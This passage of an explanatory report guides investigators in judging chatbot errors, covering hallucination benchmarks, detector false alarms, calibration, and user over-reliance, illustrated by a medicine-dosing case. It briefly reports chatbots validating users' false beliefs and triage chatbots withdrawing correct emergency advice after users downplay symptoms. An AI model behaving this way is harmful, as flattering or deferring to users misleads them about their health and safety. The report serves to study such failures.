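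Some benchmarks partly allow for this. As Fan and colleagues note, a model can raise its precision by making fewer and less informative claims, so researchers usually measure recall as well. In LongWiki, one of the HalluLens tasks that Agnimo and colleagues use, recall is the number of supported claims divided by a quota of 32. The final score combines the two:

F1@32 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

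The answer with 17 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of .85 and a recall of 17/32, or .53, which gives a score of .65. An answer with only 16 claims, all of them supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of .50, which gives a score of .67. But every supported claim counts equally toward the 32, so a remark about the colour of the tablets raises the score as much as a warning about driving. KnowMT-Bench, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues describe, comes closer to what an investigator needs because it checks answers against a list of "must-have" facts.

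An investigator can draw up such a list for a single case from the leaflet, professional guidelines or the deployer's own rules. Ideally, someone who doesn't know how the case ended should write it, since hindsight makes omissions look more important. A missing fact is an output error if a competent answer to that question would have included it and the model either had the fact or could have asked for what it needed. Marta never mentioned that she drives, but she had asked about sleepiness and the leaflet covered driving, so the answer should have included that advice. Whether the omission caused harm is a separate question, which depends on what the user would have done with the fact. A notice under the chat window that AI can make mistakes wouldn't have made up for the omission, because it contains no information about driving while taking these tablets.

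Refusals and evasions can be omissions too. Cho and colleagues define a false refusal as one where the model declines to answer although its documents contain the answer. They label an answer irrelevant when it doesn't address the question, even if its facts are in the documents. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a refusal may well take both. The reverse error is false acceptance, where the model answers although its documents lack the necessary evidence. The eight hours would be a false acceptance if the pharmacy's software had failed to read Marta's photo.

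An answer can also go wrong by accepting something false in the question. Suppose Marta had written, "Since these don't make you drowsy, can I take one just before I drive?", and the chatbot had replied, "Yes, one tablet is within the daily limit." What the chatbot said about the limit is true, and the false belief appears only in Marta's message, so an investigator who listed only the claims in the answer might miss it. To avoid this, the investigator can also list what the question assumes and note whether the answer corrected, ignored or built on each assumption. This step is especially important because, in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude distorted reality mostly by validating what users already believed.

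False premises reliably lead models into error. In *HalluScore*, which uses Arabic questions, every tested model made factual errors on questions with a false premise or confusing wording. Models do better when asked about something that doesn't exist. When Fan and colleagues used the same wording to ask about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones, the models more often declined to answer about the invented items and guessed about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item leaves enough traces in the training data to make a guess worthwhile. If they are right, a question based on a false belief about a real medicine may be more dangerous than one about a medicine that doesn't exist, because the model has more information to base a guess on.

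A chatbot can also mislead through the order in which it presents true claims or its choice of which ones to mention. In a short answer this appears as an omission, but in a long conversation it may be noticeable only by tracing the user's belief across many messages.

### How often current models get things wrong

*HalluHard* was designed to resemble difficult real conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each opening question, a language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions. The model under test has to cite a source for every factual claim. For each of the first three subjects, the judge checks up to five claims per answer in 100 conversations. For programming, where citations are rare, it checks whole answers for software packages and functions that don't exist.

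| Share with a hallucination (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5, although its programming answers got slightly worse. The average of 30.2% needs some caution because it mixes shares of claims in three domains with a share of whole answers in programming. It also doesn't measure how likely a given sentence is to be false, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, and the judge doesn't check claims without a citation.

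Most of the remaining errors were about what the sources said. On the research questions, web search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad citation from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the source still didn't support 29.5% of the claims. A working link is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's claim is supported, and someone has to read the linked page to check.

Errors also carry over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later in the same conversation, and hallucination rates rose in later turns on tasks with citations. The rates fell on programming tasks, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. An investigator who finds a false claim late in a chat should look for its first appearance, since the error may have carried over from an earlier answer.

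Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are no longer their developers' best models, but newer models don't always make fewer errors. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither can look anything up. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower. A user may therefore get a wrong answer to a question that Mythos 5 would have declined.

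*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures a narrower error, in which a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist. Attackers can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of the five models tested, at 3.63% of the packages it mentioned. In a similar study of 2024 models, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, so the best rate hardly changed in two years.

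### Detectors and their false alarms

Many companies run automatic detectors that flag suspicious answers. An investigator may learn whether a detector flagged the answer in question, but how much this proves depends on the base rate of errors, meaning how common they are.

Suppose 10% of claims are false, and a detector catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. For 1,000 claims, the results would be:

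| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 alarms are right, or 47%, because true claims are so much more numerous that a tenth of them outnumber the false claims caught. The lack of an alarm is more informative, since only 20 of the 830 unflagged claims are false, or 2.4%. In general:

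share of alarms that are right = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the same detector, 89% of flagged claims would be false if half of all claims were false, but only 7% would be if 1 in 100 claims were false.

Published results often come from test sets with a far higher error rate than real use. Half of the 808 test conversations in *K-FinHallu* contain a hallucination. On this test set, the open model Qwen3-8B detected 53% of the hallucinations, and 85% of its flags were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 9% of the faithful answers. If only a tenth of the answers had been hallucinated, just 39% of its flags would have been correct. Llama-3.3-70B detected 86% of the hallucinations but wrongly flagged about 42% of the faithful answers, so only 19% of its flags would have been correct at that lower hallucination rate.

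Cho and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters for this task, and it matched or beat much larger general models. Every detector they tested did worst at judging whether a refusal was justified. Most of the hallucinations in the set were made by having a language model slightly edit faithful answers, such as by changing a number or qualifier, so the results may not carry over exactly to errors that models make by themselves. However, Cho and colleagues found all the same types of error in the output of leading models and in a working financial chatbot.

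Some detectors need no documents because they rely on the model's own uncertainty. A language model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The simplest method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that it chose:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

If a three-token answer has probabilities of .9, .8 and .5, the product is .36. A low product suggests that the model could easily have written something else. Another method, semantic entropy, asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. In a simplified version that counts answers:

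entropy = −Σ (share of each meaning) × ln(share of each meaning)

If a model answers "twelve hours" six times out of ten, "eight" three times and "six" once, the entropy is 0.90. If it answers "eight" all ten times, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, even though every answer is wrong. The method can therefore detect guesses but not a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 such measures on four tasks with three open models. They scored each measure by the probability that it gave a bad answer higher uncertainty than a good one, so .5 is chance. Most measures did moderately to very well on short factual questions but much worse on faithfulness to supplied documents, and none was consistently reliable. The best measures for one task were rarely the best for another, and the rankings of the measures correlated at only about .1 between tasks, where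 1 means the same order.

A detector can easily seem to work for the wrong reason. On the faithfulness task with Llama-2-13B, counting the tokens in the answer scored .75, while the best measure of uncertainty scored .69. The count did well because longer answers contained more errors: 27% of the shortest fifth of answers had a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, the count was almost useless. The three models Agnimo and colleagues tested were small and already old at the time, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to today's best systems. Still, they are a reason to ask for a detector's results on the kind of question at issue before treating whether it flags an answer as evidence.

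### Why a benchmark rate or a rerun can't settle a case

A benchmark rate describes a model's answers to a particular set of questions, and it can vary enormously with the questions. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family without web search on LongFact, a benchmark about well-documented topics. On their own questions about obscure material, GPT-5's rate was 71.8%. Nobody knows which rate better applies to a question about Marta's tablets. Even if someone did, they couldn't tell from the rate whether this particular answer was wrong, but they could tell by checking it against the leaflet.

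The rate also depends on what the researchers count. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 5.02% of the packages GPT-5.4-mini mentioned were invented, the highest share of any model tested, but only 2.15% of its answers contained an invented package, the lowest share. The model refused 31.5% of the requests, and each refusal counted as an answer without an invented package. Excluding refusals raises the 2.15% to about 3.1%. The developer and a claimant's lawyer could each quote a correct figure from this study and give opposite impressions of the model.

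Companies can also choose the conditions of a test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which says that each score is the highest the model achieved at any effort level. A user may have had the model on a lower setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests. Test questions can also change. Vectara, which ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents, has replaced its test set with a larger and harder one, so scores on the old and new sets can't be compared directly. Rates are still useful for judging what a developer or deployer should have expected, as long as the tested model, settings and questions resemble those in the case.

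Asking the chatbot the same question again can't settle whether it made the original error, because models usually pick each token partly at random and can answer the same question differently. If a model gives the wrong answer in 30% of its attempts, there is a 17% chance (0.7^5) that five reruns will all be right. If it goes wrong in only 5% of attempts, even ten reruns have a 60% chance of showing no error. The company may also have changed the model or the system prompt since, and a rerun in a new chat lacks the memory and documents that influenced the original answer. A correct rerun therefore doesn't show that the saved answer is a forgery or that the user provoked it. If the error recurs, that suggests the model is prone to it, but the saved transcript remains the evidence of what the user read.

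Agnimo and colleagues faced a similar problem, because people had labelled the errors in a fixed set of answers and the labels would not have matched newly generated ones. The researchers fed the original answers back through the models and recorded the probability each model gave to every token. An investigator with access to the original model and its full input could do the same with Marta's answer, and see whether "eight" was by far the most probable option at that point or a less likely one that happened to be sampled. For most commercial chatbots, only the company has that access.

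## Finding what was lost between the user and the model

Marta's chatbot warned her about driving, and she still set off for the station. In other conversations the chatbot never reaches the right answer, because the user leaves out a fact that matters. An investigator can find out where a conversation failed by comparing four things:

1. What the model answers when it has all the relevant facts.
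2. What the user told it.
3. What it answered in the actual conversation.
4. What the user took away from that answer.

| Result of the comparison | Where to look for the failure |
|---|---|
| The model is wrong even with all the facts | The model |
| The model is right with all the facts, but the user left one out and got a wrong answer | The omission, and the model's failure to ask |
| The model is right with all the facts at once, but wrong when the user supplied them in conversation | How the model handled the conversation |
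| The answer was right, but the user came away with something else | How the chatbot presented it, how the user read it, or whether the user believed it |

One conversation can fail in several ways, so the investigator has to compare each important fact separately. Marta understood the eight-hour interval as the chatbot gave it, so the error arose before the answer reached her. She hadn't mentioned that she drives, but this did no harm because the answer warned about driving anyway. That warning was lost afterwards, between the text on her screen and what she had in mind when her brother called.

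The model doesn't always receive everything the user supplied. If the pharmacy's software failed to read Marta's photo, it would be wrong to blame her for an incomplete question.

### The comparison in an experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, made this comparison on a large scale. They gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student's sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema, and asked them to choose a course of action and name the conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o,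 Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's.

| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
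| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. They did so 18 to 32 percentage points less often in conversation, and participants named one in their final answers at least another 31 to 39 points less often. The losses before and after the chatbot's answer were about equal for GPT-4o and Llama 3, but for Command R+ the loss after the answer was more than twice the loss before it.

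To see what users had told the chatbots, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts by hand, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of these the user mentioned further symptoms later. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete openings could be from about 34% to 72%. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) also found incomplete context in the 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots they collected for *What's Up, Doc?*. Those conversations contained about 25,000 user messages, an average of just over two each, which left users few chances to add missing information.

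Participants were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from those suggestions at random.

The control group's odds of naming relevant conditions were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. Both groups had the same scenarios and the same kind of participants, so the chatbot users' lower success can't be explained by the scenarios being too hard for lay people or by paid participants not trying.

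Choosing the right course of action matters more for preventing harm than naming the right condition. Someone who suspects the wrong illness but goes to hospital in time will usually be fine. The models were much weaker at choosing the course of action, getting it right in only 56.3% of cases even when given the whole scenario. Participants with chatbots got it right in under 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. So if a user called an ambulance too late, an investigator should check what the model advises when given all the facts before looking for a misunderstanding.

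### Why the losses aren't simply the user's fault

Patients leave things out because they don't know what is important, and it is the doctor's job to find out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the interview agreed with the one they finally accepted. A chatbot can ask questions too. If a routine question would have brought out the missing fact, the user's omission and the chatbot's failure to ask are both causes of the wrong answer.

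*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a set of studies from Google, found that users preferred a chatbot that asked them for context. In the largest study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version that Google had trained to ask for context. They rated the second version as more helpful and more relevant to their situation. In interviews, people valued the questions even when these delayed the answer by several messages. The studies measured what people thought of the chatbots and did not test whether people made better decisions.

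Omissions caused only some of the loss before the answer. Bean and colleagues found that two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In two other conversations, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

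The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that had the whole scenario and instructions to act as the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with 94.9% for the models alone. More than half of the total loss therefore occurred without a human in the conversation. The instructions may explain part of this loss, since they told the simulated patient to use lay language and keep its messages reasonably short. But Sayres and colleagues cite similar research in which models did much worse when they received the facts over several messages instead of all at once.

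The loss after the chatbot's reply is harder to interpret, because participants' final answers don't show why they left out a condition that the chatbot had mentioned. They may have overlooked it, misunderstood it, or understood it and disagreed. Some may also have followed the reply correctly. GPT-4o extracted every condition named in the chatbots' replies, so "this is unlikely to be meningitis" would apparently count as mentioning meningitis, even if the user left it off the list because of that reply.

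Even a correct answer can be hard to use. *CARE-Bench*, a 2026 test of how well chatbots direct patients to the right level of care, describes replies that mix self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, so that the user can't tell what to do now. Hua and colleagues give an example from ChatGPT in July 2026. A user wrote that they were throwing up, maybe from food poisoning. The reply began with common symptoms of food poisoning and advice on fluids and bland food, then listed danger signs, and asked about age and major medical conditions only at the end. A person with diabetes who had skipped an insulin injection might have closed the chat before reaching the question about medical conditions, which mattered most.

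No standard test exists for when a presentation is bad enough to count as a failure. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) reports that two people rated 12 of the Oxford conversations with a scale designed for doctors. When a chatbot failed to respond, one rater thought it was a technical problem and the other called it "hostile". An investigator attributing a misunderstanding to poor presentation should at least get independent opinions from several readers.

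### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison with 2026 models and human participants, so the size of today's losses is unknown. Stronger medical knowledge alone can't have closed the gap in naming conditions, because the old models already scored 94.9% when they had all the facts. Any large improvement would have to come from how models conduct the conversation.

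In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on four cases. Each case began with a vague message such as "leg sore maybe pulled it."

| Behaviour across four cases and three models | No instruction | Instruction to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
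| Corrected a dangerous plan once the patient had stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

These models did usually ask questions, but often in the same message as the advice. A short standing instruction changed the order, which matters for attribution because any deployer could add one. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication when the vomiting patient first wrote in. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model and condition and call their study a demonstration, so the counts aren't estimates of how often this happens.

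Newer systems can also give a correct answer and then withdraw it. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports on triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma. These chatbots, which advise patients on how urgently they need care, recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy. But when a simulated user played the symptoms down, for example with "literally just a tiny amount", they withdrew their advice even though the user had given no new clinical information. An investigator who finds the right advice early in a transcript should therefore read on to check whether the chatbot withdrew it.

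OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, in January 2026. Hua and colleagues report that in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the feature advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. No confused user was to blame for this. However, the title of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) suggests that the design of a test can affect such figures.

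Users with medical training seem to lose less. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model made the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The cases and models differ from those in the Oxford study, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that it helps to know which facts to mention and which suggestions to take seriously.

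### Why exam questions and simulated users are poor substitutes

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, each about a condition relevant to one of the scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. If a developer defends a chatbot by citing its exam results, those results can show only that the model probably had the knowledge, which is the first of the four things to compare.

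Simulated users were a poor substitute for people in the Oxford experiment, even though holding a conversation makes them look like a better test. They chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases, compared with 43.0% for the human participants. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose correctly or none did, whereas people given the same scenario disagreed with each other. How often simulated users identified a relevant condition in a scenario did not help predict how often people would.

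Tests on other tasks found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people completing 165 customer-service tasks with 31 language models playing the customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative and seldom ambiguous or frustrated, so the systems under test succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made systems look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

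These results also limit what the newer evidence can prove, because *SIM-UT* used simulated users, and Hua and colleagues used scripts and a simulated patient. Such tests can show that a chatbot is capable of a certain failure, but not how often real patients would trigger it or what those patients would understand. Likewise, an investigator could not find out whether Marta misread the answer by having a language model play her.

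### How users misjudge a model's confidence

A user can understand every word of an answer and still misjudge how certain it is. One participant in the Oxford study explained a choice with the words "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chatbot's confident tone doesn't show that the model had good grounds for confidence.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them, in experiments with 301 people. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

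The researchers used two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) shows how far confidence is from actual accuracy. To calculate it, one groups the answers by confidence and adds up the differences, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence in group − share correct in group|

The area under the curve (AUC) shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If ties count half:

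AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer got more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right. The model and a user have the following confidence in the answers:

| | Confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Model | 40% | 5 | 2 |
| User | 90% | 5 | 3 |
| User | 80% | 5 | 3 |

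The model's ECE is 0, because its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. The user's is ½ × |.9 − .6| + ½ × |.8 − .6| = .25. The calibration gap is the difference between the two, .25.

The AUC uses the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's confidence is higher for the correct answer in 12 pairs and equal in 10, so its AUC is (12 + 5) / 24 = .71. The user's confidence is higher for the correct answer in 6 pairs and equal in 12, so the user's AUC is (6 + 6) / 24 = .50, no better than chance. The difference of .21 is the discrimination gap.

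A user can close the first gap without closing the second. If this user learned that the chatbot is right 60% of the time and assigned 60% confidence to every answer, the ECE would fall to 0 but the AUC would stay at .50. A general notice that AI can make mistakes has the same weakness, because it doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

In the experiments, people generally overestimated how accurate the models were, and they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

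| AUC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | .751 | .746 | .781 |
| Participants' confidence | .589 | .602 | .592 |

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the model's answers. Their AUC was .54 with long explanations and .57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", a difference too small to show that either was better. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the model's answers on it.

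Participants were less confident when the model wrote that it was "not sure" than when it wrote "somewhat sure" or "sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps were smaller. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They had no better source, and when they rejected the model's answer they were right only 33% of the time. Marta had a better source, so "I'm not sure about the interval" might have helped her more than similar wording helped the participants.

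These findings distinguish three ways in which she could have become too sure of the eight hours:

- If the model gave "eight" a probability of 95%, its confidence was itself mistaken, and wording that matched it would not have warned her.
- If the model gave it 50% and the chatbot stated it as plain fact, the answer hid a doubt that the model could have expressed.
- If the chatbot had written "probably eight hours, but check the leaflet" and she took this as certain, she would have misread it.

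The transcript alone can't separate the first two, because it doesn't contain the model's probabilities. ECE and AUC don't help with a single answer, because both evaluate the model's confidence over many answers.

Better wording can also only help so much. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of factual questions and finds that a model's confidence typically separates its correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of .70 to .85. At that level, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold more than half of its correct ones. Steyvers and colleagues used older models and short questions, so the gaps they measured may differ in size in a long conversation with a current chatbot.

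### How people read words like "likely"

Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words, and readers attach different numbers to the same word. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles results from earlier studies. In a 1967 study, people put "likely" at 72% on average, and in a 1982 study, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. Pooled across studies, "very likely" came to about 85%, "somewhat likely" to 59% and "not likely" to 21%. A chatbot may call a blood clot "not likely" to reassure a user, but an average reader would take that to mean about a one-in-five chance.

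"Possible" is vaguer still. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. It is therefore surprising to find it among the five expressions that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists as consistent enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. (The others are "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely".)

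How probable people think an event is depends on the event as well as the word used to describe its likelihood. Studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found that people take the same expression to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. When events were equally common, they took it to mean a higher probability for those with more severe consequences. "A possible side effect" may therefore sound more probable when the side effect is a heart attack than when it is a rash.

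An investigator should compare a user's interpretation with this normal spread before calling it a misreading. Someone who understood "likely" as 55% read it as many people do, even if the developer had 80% in mind, and the chatbot should have given a number if the difference was important. Taking "likely" to mean "certain" would be a misreading. The chatbot reassured Marta that most people don't feel drowsy on the tablets, which would be true whether 5% or 45% did. She went beyond any normal meaning of "most" when she concluded that the tablets don't cause drowsiness, but if the leaflet contained a figure such as "up to 1 in 10 people", the chatbot could have passed it on.

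### Testing what a user understood

Bean and colleagues asked participants which healthcare service they needed and which conditions led them to choose it. The answers show what people decided, but when someone departs from the chatbot's advice, they don't show whether that person misunderstood it or disagreed with it. A researcher can separate the two by asking "What did the chatbot advise?" before "What would you do?" If the user reports the advice correctly but would do something else, they chose not to follow it. If the advice was wrong and both answers match it, the researcher still has to determine whether the user relied on it too much.

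Asking people to restate advice in their own words works better than asking whether they understood it, because most people will simply say yes. Doctors use the same method with patients and call it teach-back. Questions that require someone to apply the advice are even more revealing. For Marta's chat, they might be:

| Question | Reply that fits the chatbot's answer | What a different reply suggests |
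|---|---|---|
| You take a tablet at three. When can you take the next one? | Eleven | The reader misunderstood the interval |
| When can you drive? | Five | The reader missed the warning |
| Could the tablets make you sleepy? | Yes, although most people don't feel drowsy | The reader took in only the reassurance |

These replies are judged against the chatbot's answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the chatbot said to take the next tablet at eleven, someone who replies "eleven" has understood it correctly, though taking the tablet then would be dangerous.

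Marta's restatement after the accident would be weak evidence, because she now knows the outcome, may have forgotten what she thought at the time, and has a stake in the finding if she wants compensation. Anything she wrote that afternoon, such as a message telling her brother that the tablets were harmless, would be much better evidence.

The investigator can also show the saved answer to people who resemble Marta and don't know about the accident. If 12 out of 20 think they could drive straight after a tablet, the presentation is a likely cause of her mistake, even though the 95% confidence interval is 36% to 81%. If only 1 out of 20 thinks so, her misreading was unusual, although the true share could be as high as 25%. Test readers are probably more attentive than Marta was with her brother waiting at the station, so the test may underestimate how often people miss the warning in real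 life. It also can't prove what Marta understood.

A chatbot could run a similar check during the conversation by, for example, asking a user to say the dose back before taking the first tablet. That would be tiresome for every question, but reasonable where a misunderstanding could injure someone. The chatbot can also restate what it has understood from the user. Hua and colleagues tested an instruction for models to end with a short summary that the patient could read to a clinician, including what was still unknown. With the instruction, 10 of 12 scripted conversations contained such a summary, and without it none did. A line such as "you haven't told me whether you drive" would have shown Marta what was missing from her question. Hua and colleagues recorded only whether a summary was present, so their results don't show whether patients would read it and correct its mistakes.

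## Judging whether the user relied on the answer too much

Marta took her second tablet after eight hours, as the chatbot had told her she could. To decide whether a user like her relied too much on an answer, an investigator has to know what else the user could have done and what they could have known at the time. A user can have good reasons to follow a wrong answer, and can be careless in following a right one. Most researchers, however, would call Marta's decision over-reliance whatever her reasons.

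### The usual measures

Researchers usually measure reliance by asking people the same question twice, before and after they see the AI's answer. Only cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's show which of the two the person prefers. For example, if a user and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right each time.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Total |
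|---|---|---|---|
| User switches to the chatbot's answer | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| User keeps their own answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The three simplest measures are:

switch rate = switches to the chatbot's answer / all disagreements = 80/100 = 80%

over-reliance = wrong answers adopted / all wrong answers from the chatbot = 32/40 = 80%

under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers from the chatbot = 12/60 = 20%

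The switch rate would be 80% even if the chatbot had been right every time, so it alone can't show whether switching was a good idea. Over-reliance and under-reliance rates take correctness into account, but researchers don't always calculate them the same way. The formulas in the review by Raees and Papangelis divide both by the total number of disagreements, which would change this user's rates from 80% and 20% to 32% and 12%. It therefore helps to check the denominators before comparing two studies.

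Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring reliance in two dimensions:

relative AI reliance = switches from wrong to right / all cases where the user was wrong at first and the chatbot right = 48/60 = .80

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all cases where the user was right at first and the chatbot wrong = 8/40 = .20

A user who always followed the chatbot would score 1 and 0, and a user who never did would score 0 and 1. Only someone who could tell good advice from bad would come close to 1 on both. The user in the example scores .80 and .20, as would be expected of someone who switched at random in 80% of cases.

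### Why the first answer matters, and why questionnaires can't replace it

A researcher can't distinguish reliance from coincidence without knowing the user's answer before the chatbot gave its own. If Marta had already believed that eight hours was the right interval, she would have taken the second tablet at three o'clock with or without the chatbot. If she had planned to take a tablet every six hours, the chatbot's wrong answer would have made her safer. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, both cases count as over-reliance, because the answer was wrong and she acted on it. Schemmer and colleagues' measures exclude both, because she didn't move from a right answer to a wrong one.

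Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's in at least part of the study. Nobody asks users for a first answer in ordinary conversations, and many users turn to a chatbot because they don't have one.

The measures also miss a kind of influence that is important for attribution. When a chatbot confirms something false that the user already believes, the user doesn't switch answers, so the switch rate doesn't count this as reliance. Yet the confirmation may be why the user stopped looking into it. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude distorted reality mainly by confirming false beliefs in this way.

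A trust questionnaire won't fill these gaps, because a rating doesn't show what someone would have done without the chatbot. Answers given after an accident are even weaker evidence, because they are affected by hindsight. A satisfaction survey won't fill the gaps either. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite an experiment on choosing a car in which people had a more satisfying experience with an AI search tool even when they made less accurate decisions.

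### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time on some kind of question, and the user has no better source and no way to spot the wrong answers. The sensible policy is then to follow it every time. But that means accepting every wrong answer, so the usual measure would put this user's over-reliance at 100%. The measure depends on which answers turned out to be wrong, which the user had no way of knowing.

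Hindsight can also make a user's reliance on an answer look more reasonable than it was. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on mixing medicines without thinking is equally careless whether the advice is right or wrong, but an outcome-based measure would count their reliance as appropriate if the advice was right.

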